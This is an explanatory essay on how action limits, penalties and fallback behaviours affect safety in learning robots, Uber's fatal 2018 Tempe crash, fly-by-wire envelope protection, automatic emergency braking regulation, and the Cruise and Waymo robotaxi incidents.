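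Too heavy a penalty can prevent an agent from learning a drastic movement. In *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026) trained a simulated human with three sizes of penalty for changing its commands. The heaviest penalty made walking and table-tennis footwork smoother and closer to the recordings, but the policy never learned a backflip under it, though it did with a penalty a tenth as large.

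In two other tasks, neither of which seems to require a maneuver like a backflip, a smoothness penalty did little harm or even helped. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated robot that rolls a patient over. Without the penalty, its safety figures were similar, but it completed the task less often and its force could change suddenly, which can injure a patient. A cargo drone in *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still completed its task without the penalty, though with more abrupt thrust.

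### Recovering from a push

Copying a difficult movement is different from recovering from a surprise. Two recent studies subjected walking robots to sudden disturbances, and the smoother robot did not recover worse in either study.

In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot with limits on how fast its commands could change and on the speed, acceleration and torque of its joints. The limits were much looser for the legs than for the arms because the legs must react to uneven ground. Joint acceleration, for example, was limited to 600 rad/s² in the legs and 20 rad/s² in the arms. In simulation, the robot was pushed every four seconds and returned to its commanded speed each time.

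They conclude that the limits do not impair recovery, but their evidence is a graph of the robot's speed. They did not report how often the robot fell or how hard a push it could survive. The graph compares the robot with one trained under smoothness penalties, so it cannot show whether smoothness itself impairs recovery. They also set the leg limits near the range that an ordinary walking policy used, so the limits may exclude a rare, violent step that would prevent a fall.

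*Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (Kobayashi and Yamanaka, 2026) reports that smoothing improved stability on a real four-legged robot. The method discourages a policy from reacting very differently to nearly identical states, which makes the policy less sensitive to sensor noise. When the researchers doubled the sideways speed and removed the pauses between commands, the robot fell over with the default policy but kept its balance with the smoothed one. The evidence for this is a video, and a sudden command differs somewhat from an unexpected push. The default policy already had smoothness terms in its reward, so the test compares more smoothing with less. In a simulated task that rewarded speed, stronger smoothing reduced performance.

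One possible explanation for both these results and the backflip is that moderate smoothing removes the jitter that makes a robot unsteady, while heavy smoothing also suppresses the large movements needed in extreme situations. The smoothing method may also matter. Xie and colleagues warn that a filter placed between the policy and the motors significantly reduces the response to disturbances, though they did not test this.

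### Hard limits and penalties in practice

None of these robot studies blocks abrupt actions while the robot is operating. Even the "constraints" that Panchal and colleagues use apply only during training. If a joint exceeds its limit, the training episode may end immediately, and the robot loses all remaining reward. For a leg joint, the chance of this is 25% for a slight violation and rises with the size of the violation. If a fall also ends the episode, exceeding the limit slightly for one time step is still worthwhile to prevent a fall. But five such steps in a row would have a 76% chance of ending the episode, so the training discourages a long recovery much more than a short one.

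A small enough comfort penalty hardly affects emergencies. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) trained simulated cars to cross junctions without traffic lights. A car that brakes and steers as violently as it can loses 0.0625 points per step at most, while the penalty for a collision is between 25 and 50 points, depending on speed. Ignoring the discount on later steps, the car would have to drive like this for at least 400 steps to lose as many points as it would in the mildest collision.

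After a comfort penalty was added, along with rewards for staying in the lane and holding a steady speed, the collision rate fell from 42.5% to 35.5% in light traffic and changed little in dense traffic (61.9% to 62.7%). The penalty's own effect can't be isolated from these figures. In dense traffic, the share of cars that left the road fell from 16.7% to zero, so more cars stayed on the road long enough to collide.

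The penalty for the failure itself must also be large enough, and a limit on actions can weaken it. Massiani and colleagues note that if an agent is penalized only at the moment of failure, the necessary penalty grows exponentially with the longest time the agent can spend in states where failure is already inevitable. This is because later points count for less. In their pendulum and hopper tests, each step of delay reduced a point's value by 1%.

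Gentle braking lengthens this delay. A car travelling at 20 m/s stops in 2.2 seconds if it can immediately brake at 9 m/s², but needs 8.3 seconds under comfort limits of 3 m/s² on deceleration and 0.9 m/s³ on jerk. If it starts braking slightly too late, it hits the obstacle about 2 seconds later with strong brakes and about 8 seconds later with gentle ones. With ten steps per second and the same 1% reduction per step, the crash penalty counts for about 80% of its full value at the moment of the mistake with strong brakes, but only about 43% with gentle ones. A designer who adds a comfort limit without raising the crash penalty therefore also weakens the agent's incentive to brake in time.

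Penalties and hard limits also leave different gaps in an agent's abilities. An agent trained with penalties can still take every action but may never learn to use the drastic ones, as with the backflip. A policy trained only within a hard limit may not use the extra braking well if a designer lifts the limit in an emergency.

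## The 2018 Tempe crash: an accident investigation

The investigation of the crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows which rule led to the collision. Simulations produce hundreds of collisions but rarely show this connection.

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a main road outside a crosswalk. She died at the scene. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with one Uber employee, the operator, in the driver's seat to supervise it. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), sets out the causes, and the agency's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how the software worked.

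### What counted as an emergency

Uber's software normally changed speed and direction gradually. It treated a situation as an emergency if preventing a collision would take more than 7 m/s² of braking or more than 5 m/s³ of jerk. Police calculated from the car's capabilities and the road's grip that it could brake harder than the 7 m/s² threshold, slowing at an average of 9.0 m/s² (0.92 g) at the crash site.

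When the software detected an emergency, it held back any braking for one second. During this action suppression, it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second, but the software gave her no signal that it had begun.

If the danger remained after that second, the software checked whether braking within its two limits could still prevent the collision. If so, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It would not brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

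Under these rules, the car would hardly ever brake hard in a real emergency. An emergency was by definition a situation that required harder braking than the limits allowed, and after another second of driving towards a stationary obstacle, the car would need to brake even harder. It could therefore brake hard only if the situation had eased during the wait, for example because the vehicle ahead had sped up. Otherwise, it depended on the operator.

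Uber had introduced the wait because of false alarms, which it had reason to worry about. *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, a blog post about the crash, argues that Uber's system made emergency stops too often to be used safely. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and another vehicle rear-ended the test car in 25 of them. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed unnecessary braking. It accepts that a brief suppression "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development, but objects to combining it with a rule against braking when that would only make a crash less severe.

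### The last 5.6 seconds

The car approached in the right-hand lane at almost 45 mph, or 20 m/s. The NTSB reconstructed what followed from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classified as | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
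| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; suppression begins |
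| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds; car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator turns the steering wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never identified that she was crossing the road. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and could not calculate her movement, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane and kept that classification until the next reading, it predicted that she would continue along the lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only after consistently classifying the person as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg.

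Her movement was easy to predict. The positions and lane widths in the final report imply she walked at a steady pace of roughly 1.7 m/s. A program that kept her past positions and extended her path in a straight line could have predicted the collision several seconds ahead.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the right side of the object. Herzberg was walking from left to right, so this plan would have steered the car into her path. By 1.2 seconds before impact, there was no longer room to pass, and the software detected an emergency.

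The recorded speeds imply that the car was then about 22 metres from the point of impact. It travelled almost 19 metres during the one-second wait. It lost 2.7 mph in that second only because it was already slowing for a planned right turn. The operator, who had been looking down, looked up about a second before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

Press accounts got parts of this wrong. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety* reports that the system alerted the operator as soon as suppression began, but the alert came a second later. *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn't Prevent the Deadly ...* (Meyer, May 2018) repeated a report that the software had detected Herzberg but decided it "didn't need to react right away". That fits the final second, but during the four seconds before it, the software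 had not predicted a collision.

### Why Volvo's emergency brake was off

The XC90 came with Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency brake, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both were off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to a common account, published by Fortune (2018) on the day of the preliminary findings, Uber had disabled Volvo's brake to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour.

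This account merges two statements in the NTSB's *Preliminary Report*. The first is that Volvo's functions were disabled under computer control, for which the report gives no reason. The second, which in context is about Uber's own software, is that emergency braking manoeuvres were not enabled under computer control, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two technical reasons for switching off Volvo's system. Its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for which command to follow if both systems tried to brake at once.

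These explanations come from the two companies, but the NTSB accepted that Uber was responding to "technical complexities". Business Insider reported that insiders blamed chaos within Uber for the decision to turn off the car's ability to stop itself. The technical problems could be solved, since by December 2018 Uber had moved its radars to a different frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would take priority.

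Volvo simulated what its system would have done in 20 versions of the crash, with slightly different walking speeds and crossing angles, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 versions the car missed the pedestrian because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

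Those last three results may be optimistic. The NTSB says elsewhere that the system could slow the car by at most 28 mph to protect a pedestrian, which would have left it travelling at about 15 mph. However, an independent test supports the general conclusion. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, drove the same model at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

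Volvo's system also delayed braking for about a second, but it warned the driver before the delay and braked hard after it, whether or not braking could prevent the collision.

### What harder braking could have changed

Uber's limits left the car less time to start braking and still stop before the point of impact. Under these limits, a car at 20 m/s needs 42 metres to stop, and the test car was that far from the point of impact about 2.2 seconds before reaching it. With all the grip the road offered and no delay in the brakes, it could have started braking as late as about 1.1 seconds before impact and still stopped in time. Between those two moments, the car was in the full kernel but outside the restricted one. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, near the end of that interval.

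The following counterfactual starts at that moment, with the car at 43.2 mph and 22.3 metres from the point of impact. The results are the author's calculations, not NTSB findings. The calculations treat Herzberg as stationary and ignore the braking for the planned turn.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed | Kinetic energy compared with the actual impact |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph | 100% |
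| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | 35 mph | 79% |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | 23 mph | 35% |
| 7 m/s² at once | 17 mph | 20% |
| 9.0 m/s² after a brake lag of 0.2 s | 14 mph | 13% |
| 9.0 m/s² at once | Stops 1.6 m short | 0% |

Removing the one-second wait alone would not have slowed the car even to 35 mph. The car could no longer prevent the collision within its limits, so without the wait it would have begun its gradual slowdown a second earlier. To get the result in the second row, Uber would also have had to let the car brake hard to lessen a collision it could not prevent.

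Even then, the jerk limit would have cancelled most of the benefit. At 5 m/s³, the car needs 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, and it would have hit Herzberg before braking fully. Raising the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ would have cut the impact speed by another 12 mph without increasing maximum braking.

The complete stop in the last row is borderline, because a brake lag of less than a tenth of a second would use up the spare 1.6 metres. But the car was already slowing at about 1 m/s² for the turn, and including this lowers the speeds in the second and third rows to about 31 and 22 mph. Herzberg was also moving, so every tenth of a second that braking delayed the car would have given her another 17 centimetres. This helps explain why Volvo's simulated car, which braked only 0.2 seconds earlier, usually missed her.

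If the car had been free to brake fully, recognising the emergency slightly earlier would have made a large difference. When the software first placed the object partly in the car's path, 1.5 seconds before impact, 28 metres remained. Braking at 9.0 m/s² would have stopped the car in 21 metres, or 25 with a brake lag of 0.2 seconds. Under Uber's limits, the car could no longer have stopped in time.

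An estimate published soon after the crash implies a smaller benefit from braking. The UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn't Set to Stop ...* quotes Dr. Humphreys as saying the car could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph in 1.3 seconds. This matches braking at 6.5 m/s², the emergency threshold given in the preliminary report. But a braking car covers less ground, so after 1.3 seconds it would still have been almost 5 metres from the pedestrian. If it had kept braking at that rate, it would have reached her at about 16 mph.

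### Perception, limits and supervision

The permitted actions would have been enough to prevent the crash if the software had predicted Herzberg's path correctly from the start. The car was about 107 metres away when it first detected her, and it needed only 42 metres to stop within its limits. Even a correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have left 48 metres. The main technical fault was therefore the failure to predict her path, and the limits removed most of the remaining ways to respond to that failure.

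Uber's own simulation supports this. Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software, which kept an object's past positions and expected that pedestrians might cross anywhere. According to Uber, this version classified Herzberg correctly at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began to brake with more than 4 seconds left. Steady braking at about 2.6 m/s² from that point would have stopped the car in time, so it would not have needed an emergency action. The test favours the new software, though, because Uber's engineers knew about the crash when they worked on that version.

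An attentive operator could also have prevented the crash. The NTSB calculated that she could have stopped in time if she had begun braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving a curve, when Herzberg came into a driver's normal field of view. This figure is cautious because it appears to subtract the 2.1 seconds needed to stop from the time to impact at constant speed, although a braking car covers only half as much ground in that time. A calculation based on distance gives her about 2.7 seconds.

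But the operator was looking down. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked towards where she had put it for a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system because of this distraction. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to counter *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department.

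The NTSB did not mention the braking rules in its statement of probable cause, but it concluded in a separate finding that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable made testing on public roads riskier. The braking rules and the operator's distraction are closely connected, because action suppression was acceptable only if a reliable operator was ready to take over. Uber had good evidence that its operators were not always reliable. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine.

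Uber had also removed other safeguards. In autumn 2017, it went from two operators per car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Supervisors rarely checked the video from the cameras facing the operators. Operators had to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and to pay constant attention even though they almost never needed to act. The operator in the crash had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

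Each decision is easier to defend if the other safeguards are in place. Suppression is less dangerous with two alert operators, and a single operator is less of a risk if Volvo's automatic braking is active. The danger came from combining the decisions, as with the two limits on the two-lane track, and Uber was poorly organised to check the combination. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the division had a technical system-safety team but no operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan. The head of operations acted as safety manager but had no experience in the field.

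The situation was not unusual either. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained them for this, but its software did not account for it. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the sequence of events was predictable "except for the exact time and place".

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed it in December 2018. By then it had changed both the software and the way it supervised the cars:

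| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in an emergency | 1 second | None |
| Jerk limit | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Hard braking when a collision is unavoidable | No | Yes |
| Volvo's warning and emergency brake | Off | On |
| Past positions after a change of classification | Discarded | Kept |
| Crossing away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian's possible goal | No | Yes |
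| Operators per car | 1 | 2 |
| Maximum test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

A new camera system also sounded a chime when the operator looked away from the road for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. The NTSB mentions no change to the 7 m/s² limit on braking. At 25 mph, removing the wait and raising the jerk limit cut the stopping distance from 27 metres to 11.

Before removing the wait, Uber shortened it to less than a second and tested the effect. It later told the NTSB that hard braking due to false alarms had not increased. If so, the one-second wait was no longer preventing many false reactions, and the car gained its emergency braking with few drawbacks.

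This is encouraging but weak evidence. It is Uber's own statement, and neither NTSB report gives the number of false alarms before or after the change. The cars were driving at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At that speed a car has to assess only a short stretch of road ahead, which probably makes false alarms rarer. Uber also improved the software's predictions at the same time. The old software might have braked for many imaginary hazards at 45 mph if Uber had removed the wait and changed nothing else.

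Uber later sold its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer of driverless vehicles. BTW Media reports that the NTSB closed its safety recommendation to the former Uber unit in 2024, and notes that the closure does not show how the original organisation would perform today.

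## Aircraft and road vehicles in service: actions withheld and actions triggered in error

Uber's cars were prototypes being tested. Airliners and ordinary cars, in which people have travelled far greater distances, also have automatic limits and automatic emergency actions. Investigators, regulators and manufacturers have documented cases in which these systems withheld a useful action, and others in which they reacted violently to a danger that did not exist.

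### Limits on what a pilot can do

On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to a computer, which moves the control surfaces. Engineers can therefore program the computer to keep the aircraft within its *flight envelope*, the range of speeds, angles and loads in which it flies safely. This is called *flight envelope protection*. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, says that the Airbus A380-800's protection covers load, high speed, pitch, roll and *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wings meet the air.

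The most important limit here is on *load factor*, the lift on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight. Load factor is 1 in level flight and rises when the pilot pulls up. Too high a load factor can break the aircraft, but pulling up hard may be the only way to avoid another aircraft or recover from a dive.

Some manufacturers make this limit absolute. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Special Conditions* for the Dassault Falcon 6X describe a limiter that works at all times and prevents the pilot from exceeding the limit "inadvertently or intentionally". With a soft limit, the controls resist near the edge of the envelope, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed it.

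The argument for letting pilots exceed the limit is that an aircraft can often manoeuvre beyond its design load, at some risk of damage. The FAA's *Special Conditions* for the Embraer EMB-550 acknowledge that some pilots are used to having this extra capacity to avoid collisions or recover from upsets (when an aircraft ends up at an extreme angle or speed). The FAA still saw no regulatory or safety reason to prohibit the limiter.

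A rough calculation with invented limits shows how much a hard load limit can delay an emergency climb. At a load factor of *n*, an aircraft in level flight accelerates upwards at (*n* − 1)*g*, so it needs √(2*h*/((*n* − 1)*g*)) seconds to rise by *h* metres. If the limiter stops at 2.5 but the structure could survive 3.5, rising 50 metres to miss another aircraft takes 2.6 seconds instead of 2.0, a delay of 0.6 seconds. This ignores the time needed to raise the nose.

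But a pilot with a limiter can pull the stick all the way back at once, without fear of breaking the aircraft. A pilot who has to judge the load by feel will probably build it up more slowly. If that pilot takes 1.2 seconds to reach a load factor of 3.5, the unlimited aircraft gains the 50 metres no sooner than the limited one. A hard limit can therefore make an emergency action easier to use, though weaker.

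In one set of load-factor conditions, the FAA lets the manufacturer decide whether to fit a limiter and does not cap how high the limit may be, but it does require the aircraft to remain manoeuvrable. For example, if the flight controls restrict how hard the aircraft can push its nose down, it must still respond well and, from level flight, readily reach a load factor of zero or change its path satisfactorily. To show that a change of path is satisfactory, the manufacturer should justify a pitch rate that gives enough manoeuvring capability in the most critical scenarios.

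This resembles the mathematical test for a harmless limit, which also depends on the actions that remain. But the mathematical test covers every recoverable state, whereas the manufacturer argues from chosen scenarios, which may not include the emergency that actually happens. The FAA's conditions address a possible loss and are not evidence that a limiter has ever caused a crash.

### Qantas Flight 72

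Flight envelope protection can also act when it should not. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was carrying 303 passengers from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending short spikes of false values. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to spikes in the angle-of-attack data by pitching the aircraft down, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's transport accident investigators, the ATSB.

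If this angle really is too steep, the wings lose lift, and lowering the nose is the right response. On this flight, however, the data were wrong. The command lasted less than two seconds, but FlightGlobal quotes the ATSB's finding that it threw almost all unrestrained occupants to the ceiling. At least 110 passengers were injured. A second, less severe pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later.

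The aircraft had a defence against false data, an algorithm for processing the angle of attack. flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*, a blog post, reproduces the ATSB's explanation that the algorithm was "generally very effective", but it could not handle several spikes from one unit 1.2 seconds apart. The manufacturer later redesigned the algorithm. The investigators never established why the unit began sending false data.

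False data strengthen the case for letting pilots override the limits, because a pilot may be able to tell from the horizon and the other instruments that nothing is wrong. But few pilots could recognise and counter a false command within two seconds, so for a fault this brief, better checks on the data are likely to help more than an override.

Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* quotes the ATSB as saying that this was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. The count is unusually reliable because the fleet's flying time is known and a sudden dive is hard to overlook. The rate is still very uncertain, because it rests on a single event. If such events happen at random, the true rate could be anywhere from about one per 5 million hours to one per billion (a 95% range). Judging whether the protection is worth this risk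 would also require knowing how many stalls it has prevented.

### Cars that brake for no reason

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not braked hard enough. In a false activation, the car brakes when no collision is imminent, for example because its sensors misread a steel plate on the road. The main danger is that the car behind will hit the braking car.

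Drivers of other vehicles have reported problems like those of the Hyundai cars and Daimler trucks mentioned earlier. Automotive Fleet reports that NHTSA investigated complaints of false braking in an investigation covering 400,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars, and that owners of some Honda and Mazda models also complained of unexpected braking. Most of the 400,000 Teslas may never have braked falsely.

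Regulators accept some false braking because AEB prevents many crashes. In May 2024, NHTSA adopted FMVSS 127, which requires AEB on new cars and light trucks. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that AEB halves the number of crashes in which a car hits the vehicle ahead. NHTSA expects the standard to save at least 362 lives a year.

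The standard requires AEB to work at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h for vehicles ahead and between 10 and 73 km/h for pedestrians. In track tests, the car must not touch the target.

The standard also includes two tests in which the car must not brake significantly. In one, the car approaches a 25 mm thick steel plate at 80 km/h. The plate lies flat in the middle of the lane, as plates often do at roadworks. In the other, the car drives between two stationary dummy vehicles 4.5 metres apart, as it might between parked cars in a city. The car fails either test if AEB adds more than 0.25 g (2.45 m/s²) to any braking the test itself applies.

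Consumer Reports wanted no false braking. NHTSA replied that very light braking is hard to measure and unlikely to cause a crash. Braking at 0.25 g slows a car by about 9 km/h in one second.

Suppliers objected that a manufacturer could program a car to pass any specific test, and that current sensors no longer make these mistakes. NHTSA kept the tests as a minimum but called them "by no means comprehensive". It also agreed that curves and turns, which a United Nations regulation covers, were relevant, but did not add them to the tests. A car that passes both tests may still brake unnecessarily in other situations.

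### The off switch

NHTSA bans any control whose sole purpose is to switch off automatic emergency braking (AEB), except for law enforcement. A control with another purpose may disable AEB as a side effect. For example, towing mode may turn AEB off if AEB cannot work safely with a trailer. The car may also weaken or disable AEB when it detects a malfunction, but it must then show the driver a warning.

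Carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider and allow a switch to turn off automatic emergency braking in situations such as parades, race tracks and off-road driving, or when a canoe on the roof overhangs the windscreen. NHTSA refused in November 2024. It said a well-designed system would detect the canoe and deactivate itself.

Volkswagen had submitted figures from Europe, where drivers can switch off automatic emergency braking. Across more than 30,000 cars and 12 million trips, drivers had switched it off on fewer than one trip in 20,000. The carmakers argued that a switch would therefore reduce safety very little. NHTSA was not persuaded, because roads and driving habits differ between Europe and the United States.

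The figures also suggest that false braking did not bother many of these drivers enough for them to switch AEB off. But some may not have known they could, and others may have put up with false braking because switching AEB off took several steps.

### Does a stricter standard cause more false braking?

The carmakers objected mainly to the rule against any contact in the tests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, their trade association, argued that cars would have to react earlier and would therefore brake in error more often. In its simulation of a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car, a narrow vehicle had only 0.35 seconds to recognise the pedestrian and start braking. Toyota added that a system cannot predict what the driver ahead intends to do.

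NHTSA called these risks speculative because the carmakers had no data showing that false braking would increase. But NHTSA itself acknowledged that there was too little information to quantify how often false braking happens, and it assumed in its cost-benefit analysis that the standard would not change the rate.

NHTSA's better argument was that the expected benefits are 17 to 21 times the costs. Additional false braking would have to do almost $6 billion of harm over the vehicles' lifetime to cancel the net benefit. The standard is therefore unlikely to do more harm than good, although a slightly weaker one might still be better.

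Toyota and Volkswagen proposed a standard that would let cars touch the target at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA estimated that allowing this for pedestrians would cause 2,192 more minor injuries, 34 more moderate or serious injuries and one more death a year.

Simple arithmetic suggests that the proposal would also do little to prevent false braking. At 0.9 g, the peak braking in the Alliance's simulation, a car needs only 0.44 metres to slow from 10 km/h to a stop. A car that is allowed to hit the target at 10 km/h can therefore start braking 0.44 metres later. At 65 km/h, it covers that distance in 0.02 seconds, which gives its software hardly any more time to distinguish a real pedestrian from a false one. The allowance is also smaller than the variation in stopping distance between tests, which the Alliance put at 2.5 to 3 metres.

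The permitted tolerances in NHTSA's test could add up so that a narrow car had only 0.15 seconds to react to the hidden pedestrian. NHTSA agreed that this was stricter than intended and corrected the positions.

### The delay to FMVSS 127

The standard is not yet binding on new cars. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked a federal court to review it. In April 2026, Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that litigation and a regulatory freeze had created uncertainty for carmakers.

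On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move major carmakers' deadline for meeting its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. The title of its press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, presents the delay as settled, but it is still a proposal open to public comment. NHTSA is also asking for data on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking, which it lacked in 2024.

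In 2024, the agency defended the deadline by pointing out that the share of cars avoiding a stationary vehicle in every run at 70 km/h had risen from 10% to 56% within one model year. Its administrator now says the technology has not progressed as much as expected, and preliminary tests of 2025 models found problems at high speed and in poor light. A safety group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) calls the proposal "an unnecessary delay".

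### When the fallback does the harm

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to take over, so its designers must decide in advance what it does when something goes wrong. Common fallback policies are to stop, pull over or ask a remote worker for help. Engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the stable, stopped state that such a vehicle tries to reach. But the risk of stopping depends on where the vehicle is and what is happening around it.

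On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. According to Cruise's recall report to NHTSA, the taxi steered right and braked hard but still hit her. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the taxi tried to pull over out of traffic. Fortune (2024) reports that the taxi had already stopped before it began to pull over. The woman was pinned between its wheels, and the taxi dragged her 20 feet (6 metres), severely injuring her.

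Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent found the taxi had correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists the software's errors about where the pedestrian was, which part of the taxi had hit her and where the taxi was. The two accounts are consistent if the software lost track of her only around the time of impact. Exponent also concluded that a human driver would have done better.

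No limit prevented the taxi from staying where it was, so by the test in the first section, the fault lay in perception and in the choice of action. Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions because it clears the road, but here the taxi should have stayed still.

Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars over a defect that, according to NHTSA's summary, could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Krisher (2023) reports that cars with the updated software will remain stationary in similar cases.

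Two years later, vehicles in the same city caused problems by staying still. On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across large parts of San Francisco. Videos showed several Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*).

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human for confirmation before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a power cut. But the power cut caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the backlog delayed some responses and added to the congestion.

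Requiring a car to get confirmation from staff limits when it can act, and the wait depends on how many other cars are asking. As an invented example, suppose staff can answer 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, cars wait only briefly. If a power cut raises the number to 60, the queue grows by 20 cars every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask must wait five minutes. Testing one car at a junction where the traffic lights are out would not reveal this delay, because it appears only when many cars need help at once.

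Some of the stopped taxis were also blocking other taxis, according to an analysis on the website of Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

The documented harm was congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could be far more dangerous in an earthquake, flood or fire. This is plausible because a stopped car may be safe for its passengers but still block the way for everyone else.

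Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, so it could return the cars to their depots in waves. In January 2026, Smart Cities Dive reported that the company was rolling out an update to give its cars more information about regional power cuts.

Cruise made its cars stay put in a situation where they used to move, whereas Waymo needed its cars to keep moving in one where they used to wait. A general rule such as "when in doubt, stop" would have helped the pedestrian under the Cruise taxi but made the jam in San Francisco worse. A fallback action, like any other, therefore has to depend on the situation, and the car must recognise that situation correctly after something has already gone wrong.

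### Counting emergencies that did not happen

These cases show that false data can trigger a dangerous dive and that a cautious fallback can drag a pedestrian along the road, but they don't show how often such failures happen. The complaints about false braking illustrate why rates are hard to estimate. Hyundai's recall lists about 9 reports per 10,000 cars, and the investigation of Daimler trucks lists about 14 per 10,000. The trucks may not brake falsely more often per kilometre, because trucks usually cover far greater distances than cars and professional drivers may be more likely to report a fault. Many false activations are probably never reported to the regulator.

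Records of withheld actions are even sparser. If a limiter weakens a pilot's evasive pull-up and the aircraft still avoids a collision, there may be nothing to investigate, so accident records don't show how often limits operate harmlessly. A limit that contributes to a crash may also go unnoticed unless investigators can reconstruct which commands the software withheld, as they did in Tempe.

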